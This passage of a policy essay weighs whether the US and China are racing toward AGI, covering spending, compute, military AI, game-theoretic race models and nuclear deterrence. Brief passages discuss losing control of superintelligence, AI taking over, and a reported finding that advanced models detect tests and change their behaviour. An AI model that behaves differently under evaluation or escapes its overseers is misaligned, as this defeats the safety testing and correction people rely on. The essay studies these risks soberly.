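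Politicians are just as flexible, and they drew different policy lessons from the R1 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". He wanted more bipartisan work on AI. David Sacks said the same model proved Trump right to cancel Biden's order on AI safety.

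Critics can also accuse those who want to slow down of acting from self-interest. When Amodei called for a slowdown in a September 2026 essay, Chinese experts said American companies were trying to protect their lead. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has its own reasons for printing this, but Ma had a point, because Amodei's essay also asked for tighter chip controls.

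A claim is worth checking when the people making it stand to gain from it, especially if they also control the evidence. Rendall and his co-authors accept that some advocates of racing are sincere, but they compare the technology industry to earlier lobbies that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. Outsiders can't easily tell how good an unreleased model is or how long a safety test would delay it. Lawmakers could reasonably ask a company that cites China to estimate how many weeks a proposed rule would delay it, and to show how it reached that figure.

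### Racing and safety

Someone can believe the rivalry is real and still think racing is a mistake. Rendall and his co-authors fear that racing could make people lose control of AI altogether. A developer in a hurry has less time to make its models safe and may move people and money away from that work. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks, and discourages the United States and China from cooperating on safety research.

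Some officials openly accept this trade-off. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to put AI into various military systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). Alignment means making AI systems act in line with human goals.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. If the team wins, s is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one. The enmity e ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it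 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the other team can expect a score of (1 − e)s. It is therefore willing to cut its own safety to (1 − e)s in order to win, but no further. The leader stays ahead only if the difference between the two safety levels is no bigger than its lead:

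s − (1 − e)s ≤ Δ, so s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2, the leader can't get the chance of disaster below 80 percent if e is 1, or below 60 percent if e is 0.5. If e is 0.2, the leader can take full precautions and still win.

People who want to slow China down are trying to increase Δ. Critics would rather reduce e, and they worry that talk of a race for the free world's survival raises it. The model supports both ideas, but it assumes that the leader will use its whole lead for safety, which Hegseth's remark gives some reason to doubt. Slowing China down also does nothing about competition among American companies.

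Competition between companies is also a problem for some of the critics' arguments. Arbel and Tokson think developers would test their systems more carefully if Washington stopped treating AI as a race, partly to avoid being sued. But the companies would still compete for customers and investors, which would give them plenty of reason to hurry.

Advocates of racing can also point out that American caution won't help if someone else is careless. Rendall and his co-authors acknowledge this danger, citing a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They propose working with other countries, including China, on safety research, so that whoever builds superintelligence first is more likely to know how to control it. This research could go ahead without a moratorium on AI, which House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected in September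 2026 because he thought America would lose its edge over China. But methods that make a model easier to control often also make it more useful, so officials who want to slow China down may not want to share them.

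## Is China racing for the same thing?

The argument that American caution would hand China the lead assumes that China is trying to take it. Someone who expects a race can see one in almost any Chinese announcement about AI, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as evidence. Five signs would set a race to AGI apart from heavy investment in a useful technology:

- a declared aim, meaning that the government or leading companies name AGI as the goal, preferably with a date or a budget
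- money on a scale that ordinary sales would not justify, spent on the largest models more than on applications
- compute under central direction, with the state taking chips from less urgent users for a few huge training runs
- secrecy about methods, weights and staff
- moves timed to the rival's, so that each side speeds up when the other does

Few races would show all five. For example, Apollo's goal was public, while the Manhattan Project's was secret. Companies can also race when their government does not, so the table has separate assessments for companies and governments.

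| | American companies | US government | Chinese companies | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared aim | AGI or superintelligence | Dominance in AI, loosely defined | AGI, at several companies | Wide use of AI; AGI barely mentioned |
| Money | Very large | Small beside the companies' | About a sixth of the US total, growing fast | Mostly for chips |
| Central direction of compute | No, but five companies own most of it | No | No | No sign of it |
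| Secrecy | Leading laboratories guard weights and methods | No known secret programme | Many publish their weights | Some travel limits |
| Moves timed to the rival's | Mostly to one another's | Yes | Mostly to the supply of chips | Yes, towards self-reliance |

### What each country spends

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. In *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026), Rhodium Group puts American data centre investment at about $800 billion for the year and expects Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure, twice as much as in 2025.

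As a share of national output, that is roughly 2.5 percent for the United States and a little over 0.6 percent for China. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of American output in their peak years. Both countries have exceeded that share without a government crash programme, because companies also build data centres to rent out computing power and sell advertising. For the same reason, one can't tell from the totals alone who is racing for AGI.

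Sales are a slightly better guide. Revenue from Chinese AI laboratories covers less than 8 percent of this year's spending, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), and China's AI models together bring in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report. The gap could mean Chinese companies are betting on something far bigger than chatbots, but Tencent and Alibaba can also earn the money back through better-targeted advertisements and shopping recommendations, according to a report by the investment bank Jefferies, as summarized by the Chinese financial site JRJ.

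Recorded Future, a security company, judged in 2025 that the Chinese state probably spends more on AI than American governments do, but found that private investment was far larger in American AI companies than in Chinese ones. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by the German research institute MERICS, finds that Beijing gives its heaviest support to semiconductors. Rhodium expects any further increase in state investment to go to chips too, rather than to the laboratories that build the most advanced models.

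Chip subsidies are poor evidence of whether China is racing, because a government would fix its chip shortage first whether it was racing patiently or only wanted protection from American export controls. State funding for the best laboratories' largest training runs would be stronger evidence that it is. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Beijing could easily afford it, so unless DeepSeek has turned the money down, the government has let a shortage of cash hold back the country's best-known AI laboratory.

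### How reliable the Chinese figures are

Rhodium surveyed 13 companies and relied heavily on companies' stated spending plans. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was not among the 13, yet Rhodium names ByteDance's plan as the largest contributor to this year's growth. Outsiders know little about that plan. In May 2026, The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* relayed a report of just over 200 billion yuan for the year. The Straits Times reported the same month that ByteDance was discussing up to $70 billion, and one of its sources gave a range of 400 to 500 billion yuan. The gap between the two reports equals a fifth to a third of Rhodium's total for China.

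Other totals depend on which companies the analyst counts. Bloomberg estimated that China's leading internet companies would spend nearly $66 billion in 2026, according to World Journal's *中美科技巨頭AI投資風格大不同*. ByteDance alone was discussing spending more than that.

The choice of period can also make China appear to be either sprinting or falling behind. By Jefferies' count, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 126 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, 105 percent more than a year earlier, while the three big American cloud businesses raised their spending by 88 percent. Over the last four quarters combined, Chinese cloud companies' spending grew by 30 percent and their American competitors' by 76 percent.

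The anonymous website *US vs China*, citing Stanford University's AI Index, gives a much wider gap. It puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or 23 to 1. But such figures mainly count money that investors put into AI companies, and leave out most of what a company like Tencent spends from its own profits.

Public spending is even harder to count, because Chinese budgets are opaque and state funds, state banks and state-owned companies overlap. Meta-Guide's *China's accelerated rise in AI power and global competition* cites CSET's estimate that public spending on AI research was a few billion dollars in 2018, far below the figures widely quoted at the time.

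Price differences make the comparison even harder. The Straits Times notes that data centres cost much less to build in China, so the same money may buy more there. But chips make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, and Chinese buyers have been paying a large premium for the best ones.

These uncertainties would have to add up to an enormous error to change the ranking. If Rhodium had missed a third of Chinese spending, the true figure would be about $209 billion, still about a quarter of the American one.

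### How much compute China has, and who directs it

Training a very large model takes a great deal of compute, however much money a developer has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method. Peak speed leaves out memory and networking, which are weak points of Chinese chips, so the method probably overstates how well they perform.

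Three estimates all put China far behind the United States in AI compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates shares of about 10 percent for China and 72 percent for the United States, based on where chips have gone since 2022. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures electrical power and puts China at about 11 percent, but this method makes China's share look larger because Chinese chips need more electricity to do the same work.

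Smuggling is the biggest unknown. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's compute. If the rest of the estimate is right, China had between 1.6 and 2.9 million in total.

The gap between the low and high estimates of smuggled chips is wide enough, in theory, to hide a very large secret project. It is larger than the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100 chips, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. But someone would have to gather the smuggled chips from many buyers, install them together and supply about as much power as a city uses. Epoch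 estimated Horinger's size partly from satellite images and its cooling equipment, and a site more than ten times as powerful would be hard to hide.

There is also no public sign that Beijing is gathering chips for one project. Transformer found no concerted government move to centralize compute, which it considers necessary for a serious state-led effort to build AGI. The current Five-Year Plan calls for a national computing network, but this mainly lets users in one province rent spare capacity in another. Training a frontier model requires chips close together that exchange data constantly, so linking scattered data centres would not help much.

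ByteDance is also building a $25 billion project in Thailand and another data centre in Finland. These sites suit a company that wants Nvidia chips and foreign customers, but they would be a strange choice for a secret national programme because the host governments could inspect them or shut them down.

American compute is far more concentrated, but private companies control it. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The US government doesn't tell them what to train, so if a race required central direction, the United States would not be in one either.

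### The evidence for a Chinese race

Several Chinese companies openly aim for AGI, including DeepSeek and Zhipu. Amadori and colleagues also count Alibaba among the established technology companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

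ByteDance has behaved even more like its American competitors. It spent about $25 billion on capital projects in 2025 and earned about $50 billion in profit. It discussed spending $70 billion in 2026, more than a year's profit, and $100 billion in 2027 if conditions were good. Those plans could change from quarter to quarter, and ByteDance has hundreds of millions of chatbot users to serve. Still, anyone who says that Chinese companies are only interested in cheap applications has to explain why one of them would consider such a risk.

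In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years to companies throughout the AI supply chain. Spread evenly, that would be 200 billion yuan a year, about a fifth of this year's Chinese spending on AI infrastructure. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists state-dominated banks and state-backed venture funds among the main sources of money for AI. State investors have led some of the industry's largest financing rounds, and ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that the investors' terms now help determine what companies build.

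Beijing could therefore push companies towards AGI without announcing a programme. But much of this money is tied to industrial goals, and the Bank of China's promise covered robots and new materials as well as AI models. A provincial fund that wants a factory in its own province has little reason to pay for training a model in Hangzhou.

China's travel limits look more like preparation for a race. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, and *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Governments restrict the travel of scientists whose work they consider strategic. But officials also feared that Washington might detain an executive to gain leverage. They believed this had happened in 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief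 at America's request.

Travel limits are also an odd way to keep secrets when companies publish the finished product, as DeepSeek does with the weights of its main models. Some companies have become less open. Alibaba has withheld the weights of some of its largest models, but it could have done that to protect sales, as OpenAI does.

### Whether China lacks the means or the wish

People who doubt that China is racing for AGI mostly study what the government does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Chinese developers were "racing along other axes of progress", namely efficiency, adoption and physical integration, including robots. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage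 a "dangerous fiction".

*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), describes a similar difference. American laboratories are betting on models that need huge amounts of computing power, while China has organized itself around open models and rapid deployment. The paper is useful support for those who doubt that China is racing for the same thing, because the commission had called for an AGI crash programme and had no obvious reason to play down a Chinese race.

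But China might be pursuing adoption because it lacks the resources to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that relying entirely on scale would not make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones. If these shortages are the reason, China could start racing as soon as they ease.

Tencent's capital spending drifted down in 2025 because it could not get enough chips. The shortages eased somewhat in 2026. When domestic chips became more plentiful and access to Nvidia's seemed to be improving, Chinese companies doubled their spending. This is rough evidence that they had been waiting for chips rather than choosing restraint.

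The government behaved differently. In November it was holding up about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips had more than seven times the computing capacity of the Horinger data centre. A government that thought AGI was two years away and that the winner would take everything would have let them in and worried about dependence on them later.

Chinese factories can't quickly replace those chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent in 2028 without foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of these memory chips in 2028, Epoch calculates that its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. By choosing self-reliance, Beijing is accepting several years with much less compute.

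China does not seem to be sprinting to AGI, but calling the race a "dangerous fiction" is too strong where its companies are concerned, since several plainly want AGI and are spending heavily. Rendall and colleagues are more careful, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If Beijing suddenly allowed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips and gave most of them to one or two laboratories, that would be good evidence that it had decided to race.

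American policy is easier to read as a race than Chinese policy is. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes a belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantage through chip design, cloud infrastructure and innovation. Beijing has reacted strongly to the export controls that followed from this belief, but mainly by trying to make its own chips.

### The contest in military AI

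An arms race in military AI doesn't require either country to want AGI, and the two governments do react to each other in this area. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said its purpose was to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. In September 2025 the People's Liberation Army paraded large uncrewed submarines and combat drones through Beijing, including drones meant to fly alongside piloted fighters.

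The Pentagon has since tried to put AI into nearly everything it does. Its AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 aims for "American Military AI Dominance", according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. It calls for giving three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models, as Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports. More than 1.3 million had used the department's own service, GenAI.mil, within about five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. Much of that use is presumably office work, so the number is a poor measure of fighting power.

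Military AI budgets are hard to compare. In 2021 CSET estimated from Chinese procurement records that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The Pentagon asked for about $800 million that year. CSET and the Pentagon counted different things, so these figures don't show that China was spending twice as much. If a missile uses AI to recognize its target, an accountant could count the whole missile, the guidance software or nothing.

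The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, which covers vehicles as well as software. China's published defence budget has no comparable line. We can be fairly sure that both armed forces are spending much more than they did five years ago, but we can't be sure which is spending more.

An incident in the spring of 2026 suggests what can go wrong when an armed force adopts AI quickly. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how an American intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, which the chatbot misidentified, and had then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. According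 to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report and found the mistake.

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) argues that the incident deserved far more attention than speculation about rogue AI. His account and the other published versions rely on CNN's report, which was based on unnamed sources. The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

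If the story is true, the analyst and the people who passed the report on trusted a chatbot far too much. The story is weaker evidence that competition with China caused the mistake, since the United States was at war with Iran and had other reasons to hurry. Chinese officers may be making similar mistakes, but the Chinese press would be very unlikely to report them.

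## Would the first to build superintelligence gain lasting dominance?

Even if China does decide to race for superintelligence, the strongest case for trying to beat it depends on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage. AI would first have to take over AI research, and a small lead would have to grow into a large one. The leader would then have to gain military means that rivals could not counter, and use them to stop everyone else from ever catching up. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen, which is still high enough to worry a defence ministry.

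### AI research without people

AI already does some of the work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts that the company's employees wrote their own code at first, began copying short snippets from chatbots around 2023, and later had AI agents that could write and edit entire files. But research also involves thinking of experiments and working out why most of them failed.

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested AI agents on this harder part, according to The Decoder. It used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and where 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. After interviewing two leading contributors, METR estimated that people had spent about 16 hours on each one-percent gain, mostly on ideas that did not work. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 trying to improve a version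 that people had already tuned heavily, and they made only small contributions. That version dates from March 2026 and stronger models have come out since, so the result may not hold for long.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low apples in an orchard and leaves the high ones to people. If that is right, a burst of easy gains could look like the start of runaway progress, then stop once the agent had found all the improvements within its reach. In the model, how hard a problem the agent can solve matters more than how fast it works.

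### Whether a small lead would grow

Even if AI did all the research, progress might not speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes ordinary feedback, which most technologies have, from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up its own progress without any more people or chips. Some earlier writers assumed that fully automating research would be enough to cause such acceleration. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors say they want to know whether AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, will start growing even faster.

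AI that does its own research might not improve faster and faster, because good ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each time its software becomes twice as good, it can do twice as much research. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the doublings speed up, taking 12 months, then 9, then just under 7. If each takes three times as much work, they slow down, taking 12 months, then 18, then 27.

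When progress speeds up like this, the leader's advantage in software quality can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. A rival that stays six months behind starts out about half a doubling short. By the leader's eighth doubling, in the fourth year, the rival's software is only about a seventh as good. When progress slows down, a six-month lead matters less and less.

Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, but researchers have estimated today's gap. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. That is slightly less than David Sacks's estimate of six to nine months for America's overall lead.

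Comparisons of released models leave out any models the leading companies use only internally, so the true gap may be bigger. The measurements also come from a time when people still direct most of the research, so while they are good evidence that a company can't easily get far ahead under present conditions, they are poor evidence about what would happen if AI took over the research.

It is also unclear how large a lead would need to be to bring lasting dominance. *Against racing to AGI* pictures AI progress as numbered levels. An army with level 30 AI might easily beat one with level 15 AI but have no decisive advantage over one with level 29 AI.

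### Copying, theft and cheaper methods

*Against racing to AGI* cites an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller gains, so catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. A follower can also train its model on the leader's outputs. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but it would then lose the sales that help pay for its chips.

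Spies could steal the model itself. A widely used scale for AI company security has five levels, and a company at the top level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 *Against racing to AGI* put the companies at level 2 or 3 and argued that reaching level 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months of quick fixes.

However, a country that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. By one of Epoch AI's estimates, China has about a seventh of America's computing power, so it could run only about a seventh as many copies of the same AI researcher. The theft would close the gap only temporarily, so espionage would help a trailing country catch up much less when AI does the research than when people do.

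Better algorithms might let the leader pull away, but they also let latecomers reach the same level with fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that they will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A leader would therefore not keep its monopoly forever just by staying ahead.

### Nuclear deterrence

According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. If so, the first country to build superintelligence could demand tribute from the others or annex them. LawAI is unsure whether the plan would work.

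In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that the first state to build superintelligence wouldn't gain lasting dominance. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it. Having thousands more warheads doesn't change that, and Fearon argues that an economic boom driven by AI wouldn't either. To attack safely, a state would need to destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of those that survived.

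To destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, the first to build superintelligence would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, without a rehearsal. If the rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, the chance of destroying them all is about 37 percent (0.99^100). Even at 99.9 percent per weapon, there is roughly a one in ten chance that a weapon survives and the attacker loses a city. The defender can make the task harder by using decoys or by moving submarines into lakes such as Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy ships can't follow.

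A perfect missile defence would be even harder to build. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state could instead smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

An attacker might instead break into the computers that control the weapons. Fearon thinks that states could isolate these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use codes printed on paper, and that any disruption would probably be temporary. This is the weakest part of his argument, because one flaw in the command system could disable many weapons at once, and the calculation about independent attempts would no longer apply.

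Rendall and colleagues object that we can't know the limits of what something so much cleverer than we are could do. They point out that viruses were dangerous before modern medicine, even though nobody could have conceived of one. Fearon anticipates this objection. He argues that if we assume AI could have any power consistent with the laws of physics, racing for it makes no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

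A more practical objection is that submarines and bombers take years to build, and a state may not realize it needs more of them until it is too late. But the leader has to build things too. Dumbacher (2025) argues in *The Path of Most Resistance* that AGI would be an information technology, which has military effects only when someone connects it to weapons or infrastructure. Rivals would then respond, as Russian and Ukrainian forces did when they got around radio jamming by guiding drones through fibre-optic cables. A leader that had to produce billions of drones would give its rivals some warning.

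Fearon's argument also applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons. He expects AI to help armed forces seize territory from countries without such weapons, and to help even in fights between nuclear powers over less vital territory. His example is a Chinese attack that disables American forces near Taiwan. The country leading in AI could dominate much of the world this way without testing another country's nuclear deterrent, though the United States and China would still be unable to conquer each other.

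### Invention and adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that inventing a technology first decides which country becomes most powerful. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology strengthens a country only as it spreads through the whole economy, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. In the late 19th century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more by using machine tools in many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, while the United States trained more software engineers and used computers more widely.

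Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied the same reasoning to armed forces. *Against racing to AGI* reports that they think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. If they are right, the United States could build AGI first and still fall behind, so it should worry less about which Chinese company might build AGI and more about the Chinese government's plan to put AI into factories and offices.

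But AI may spread faster than earlier technologies because AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself, such as redesigning factories and training workers, which electricity could not do. Fearon answers that a new weapon requires thousands of decisions by people who want different things, and that even a brilliant plan doesn't make them agree. An admiral who stands to lose his aircraft carriers, for example, may resist a plan however good it is. A government could avoid some of these disputes by building new automated factories and forces from scratch, but it would still need money and land.

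### Making a lead permanent

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The first country with superintelligence would also have to decide whether to stop rivals from building theirs. As methods became cheaper, stopping them would require policing laboratories and data centres worldwide indefinitely, including those of nuclear powers.

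Superintelligence might be very good at this kind of policing. Aschenbrenner also hoped that America could get its way peacefully, by offering China a share of the benefits. Rendall and colleagues point out that much would have to go right. China would have to refrain from attacking before America reached superintelligence. America would then have to intimidate China into accepting American rules, or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

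The leader would also have to stay in control of its own AI. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a runaway burst of AI research is the most likely way to get a commanding lead, but also makes people more likely to lose control of AI. If they did, no country would dominate the world, though AI might.

### The self-defeating race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. These assumptions make racing attractive, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they are also strong reasons not to race.

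Suppose the United States starts a crash programme. If Chinese spies can steal the results, America's lead disappears. If they can't, China may attack the programme while it still has the chance. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out:

- China might not realize what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing for it, and America has no need to hurry.
- America might keep the programme secret. But a project of that size would show up in electricity use, chip supplies and the movements of researchers.
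- China might hold back from attacking because it expects to win. But it would expect this only in a close race, which would leave America no time to spare for safety.

Winning would bring further dangers. A superintelligence that could defeat any army would threaten the survival of the country that built it if people lost control of it. A decisive lead requires a sudden jump in ability, which would leave very little time to develop safeguards. If people kept control, the company or officials in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. They could use it to stage a coup and end the democracy the country had raced to protect.

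Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would rather hold back than race if it trusted the other to hold back too. In their example, each scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone scores 2 and leaves the other with 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is more than one ninth. The numbers are illustrative. If each country scored 3 instead of 10 when both held back, p would have to be more than one half.

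This is a strong argument against Aschenbrenner's kind of race, but it has little force against Sacks, who wants the world to use American technology and doesn't need to believe in decisive military advantage. It also leaves open the possibility that China's leaders, who may not take superintelligence seriously today, will do so in two years, which would give America a reason to hurry now. Rendall and colleagues think leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. They also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, but think the danger of war would be much greater once the rival's AI was obviously improving itself rapidly.

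Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing makes sense. Suppose American leaders think that if they build superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of escaping their control. They also think that if they hold back, China has a 20 percent chance of building it, which they consider as bad as losing control. They should then build it, unless they can reach an agreement that makes China less likely to do so.

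In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would gain dominance at all. They give each country a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone also gets 3, because the benefit of winning is so doubtful, and its rival gets 0. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing is never worse for a country than holding back, and it is better if its rival races. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

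Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also Rendall's co-authors. Dung also contributed to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Because these papers share authors, their agreement is weaker support than agreement among separate groups would be.

Sarah Kreps disagrees with much of this in the collection she wrote with colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which neither country knows how far the other has got. A faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Openness would help, but countries that believe the winner will take everything have strong reasons to hide their progress.

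### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Many people who accept these dangers still want America to lead, so that it has time to be careful. Their best argument is that a month's delay just before superintelligence could improve safety more than a month's delay today, and the country that is ahead can most easily delay then. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that researchers may learn most about safety from models that are nearly as capable as the dangerous ones, and that those models may do some of the research themselves.

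But racing for a lead also reduces the time for safety work. Suppose developers would take two years to get from today's models to dangerous ones at an unhurried pace, but one year if they race. If the winner then pauses for all of a six-month lead, it has had 18 months to work on safety, instead of the 24 it would have had if nobody had raced. If its rivals would have raced anyway, the lead has given it six extra months.

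Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma that makes even those six months harder to get. The longer America's lead, the more time it would have for safety work, but the more reason China would have to attack.

Six months might be enough to fix a particular fault in a model, but it is very little time to negotiate a treaty, pass laws against misuse or decide which work people should never hand over to AI. *Against racing to AGI* describes several dangers that call for measures like these and would remain even if engineers learned to make AI do exactly what its owners intended.

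The leader also has to recognize when its AI is safe enough to keep developing. Rendall and colleagues report that today's most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Even a careful developer could therefore spend its whole lead on testing and still misjudge whether its AI is safe.

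## Does AI resemble the weapons that nonproliferation was made for?

The case for nonproliferation depends on how much harm AI can help people do and on whether governments can stop AI from spreading. Unlike the case for racing, it doesn't depend on who builds superintelligence first. If AI is as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction but nobody can contain it, nonproliferation is a poor response.

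### Beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on biological weapons comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the best AI models of the time, with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

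Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on some parts of the work. For example, 69 percent of them kept cells growing, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, though this difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

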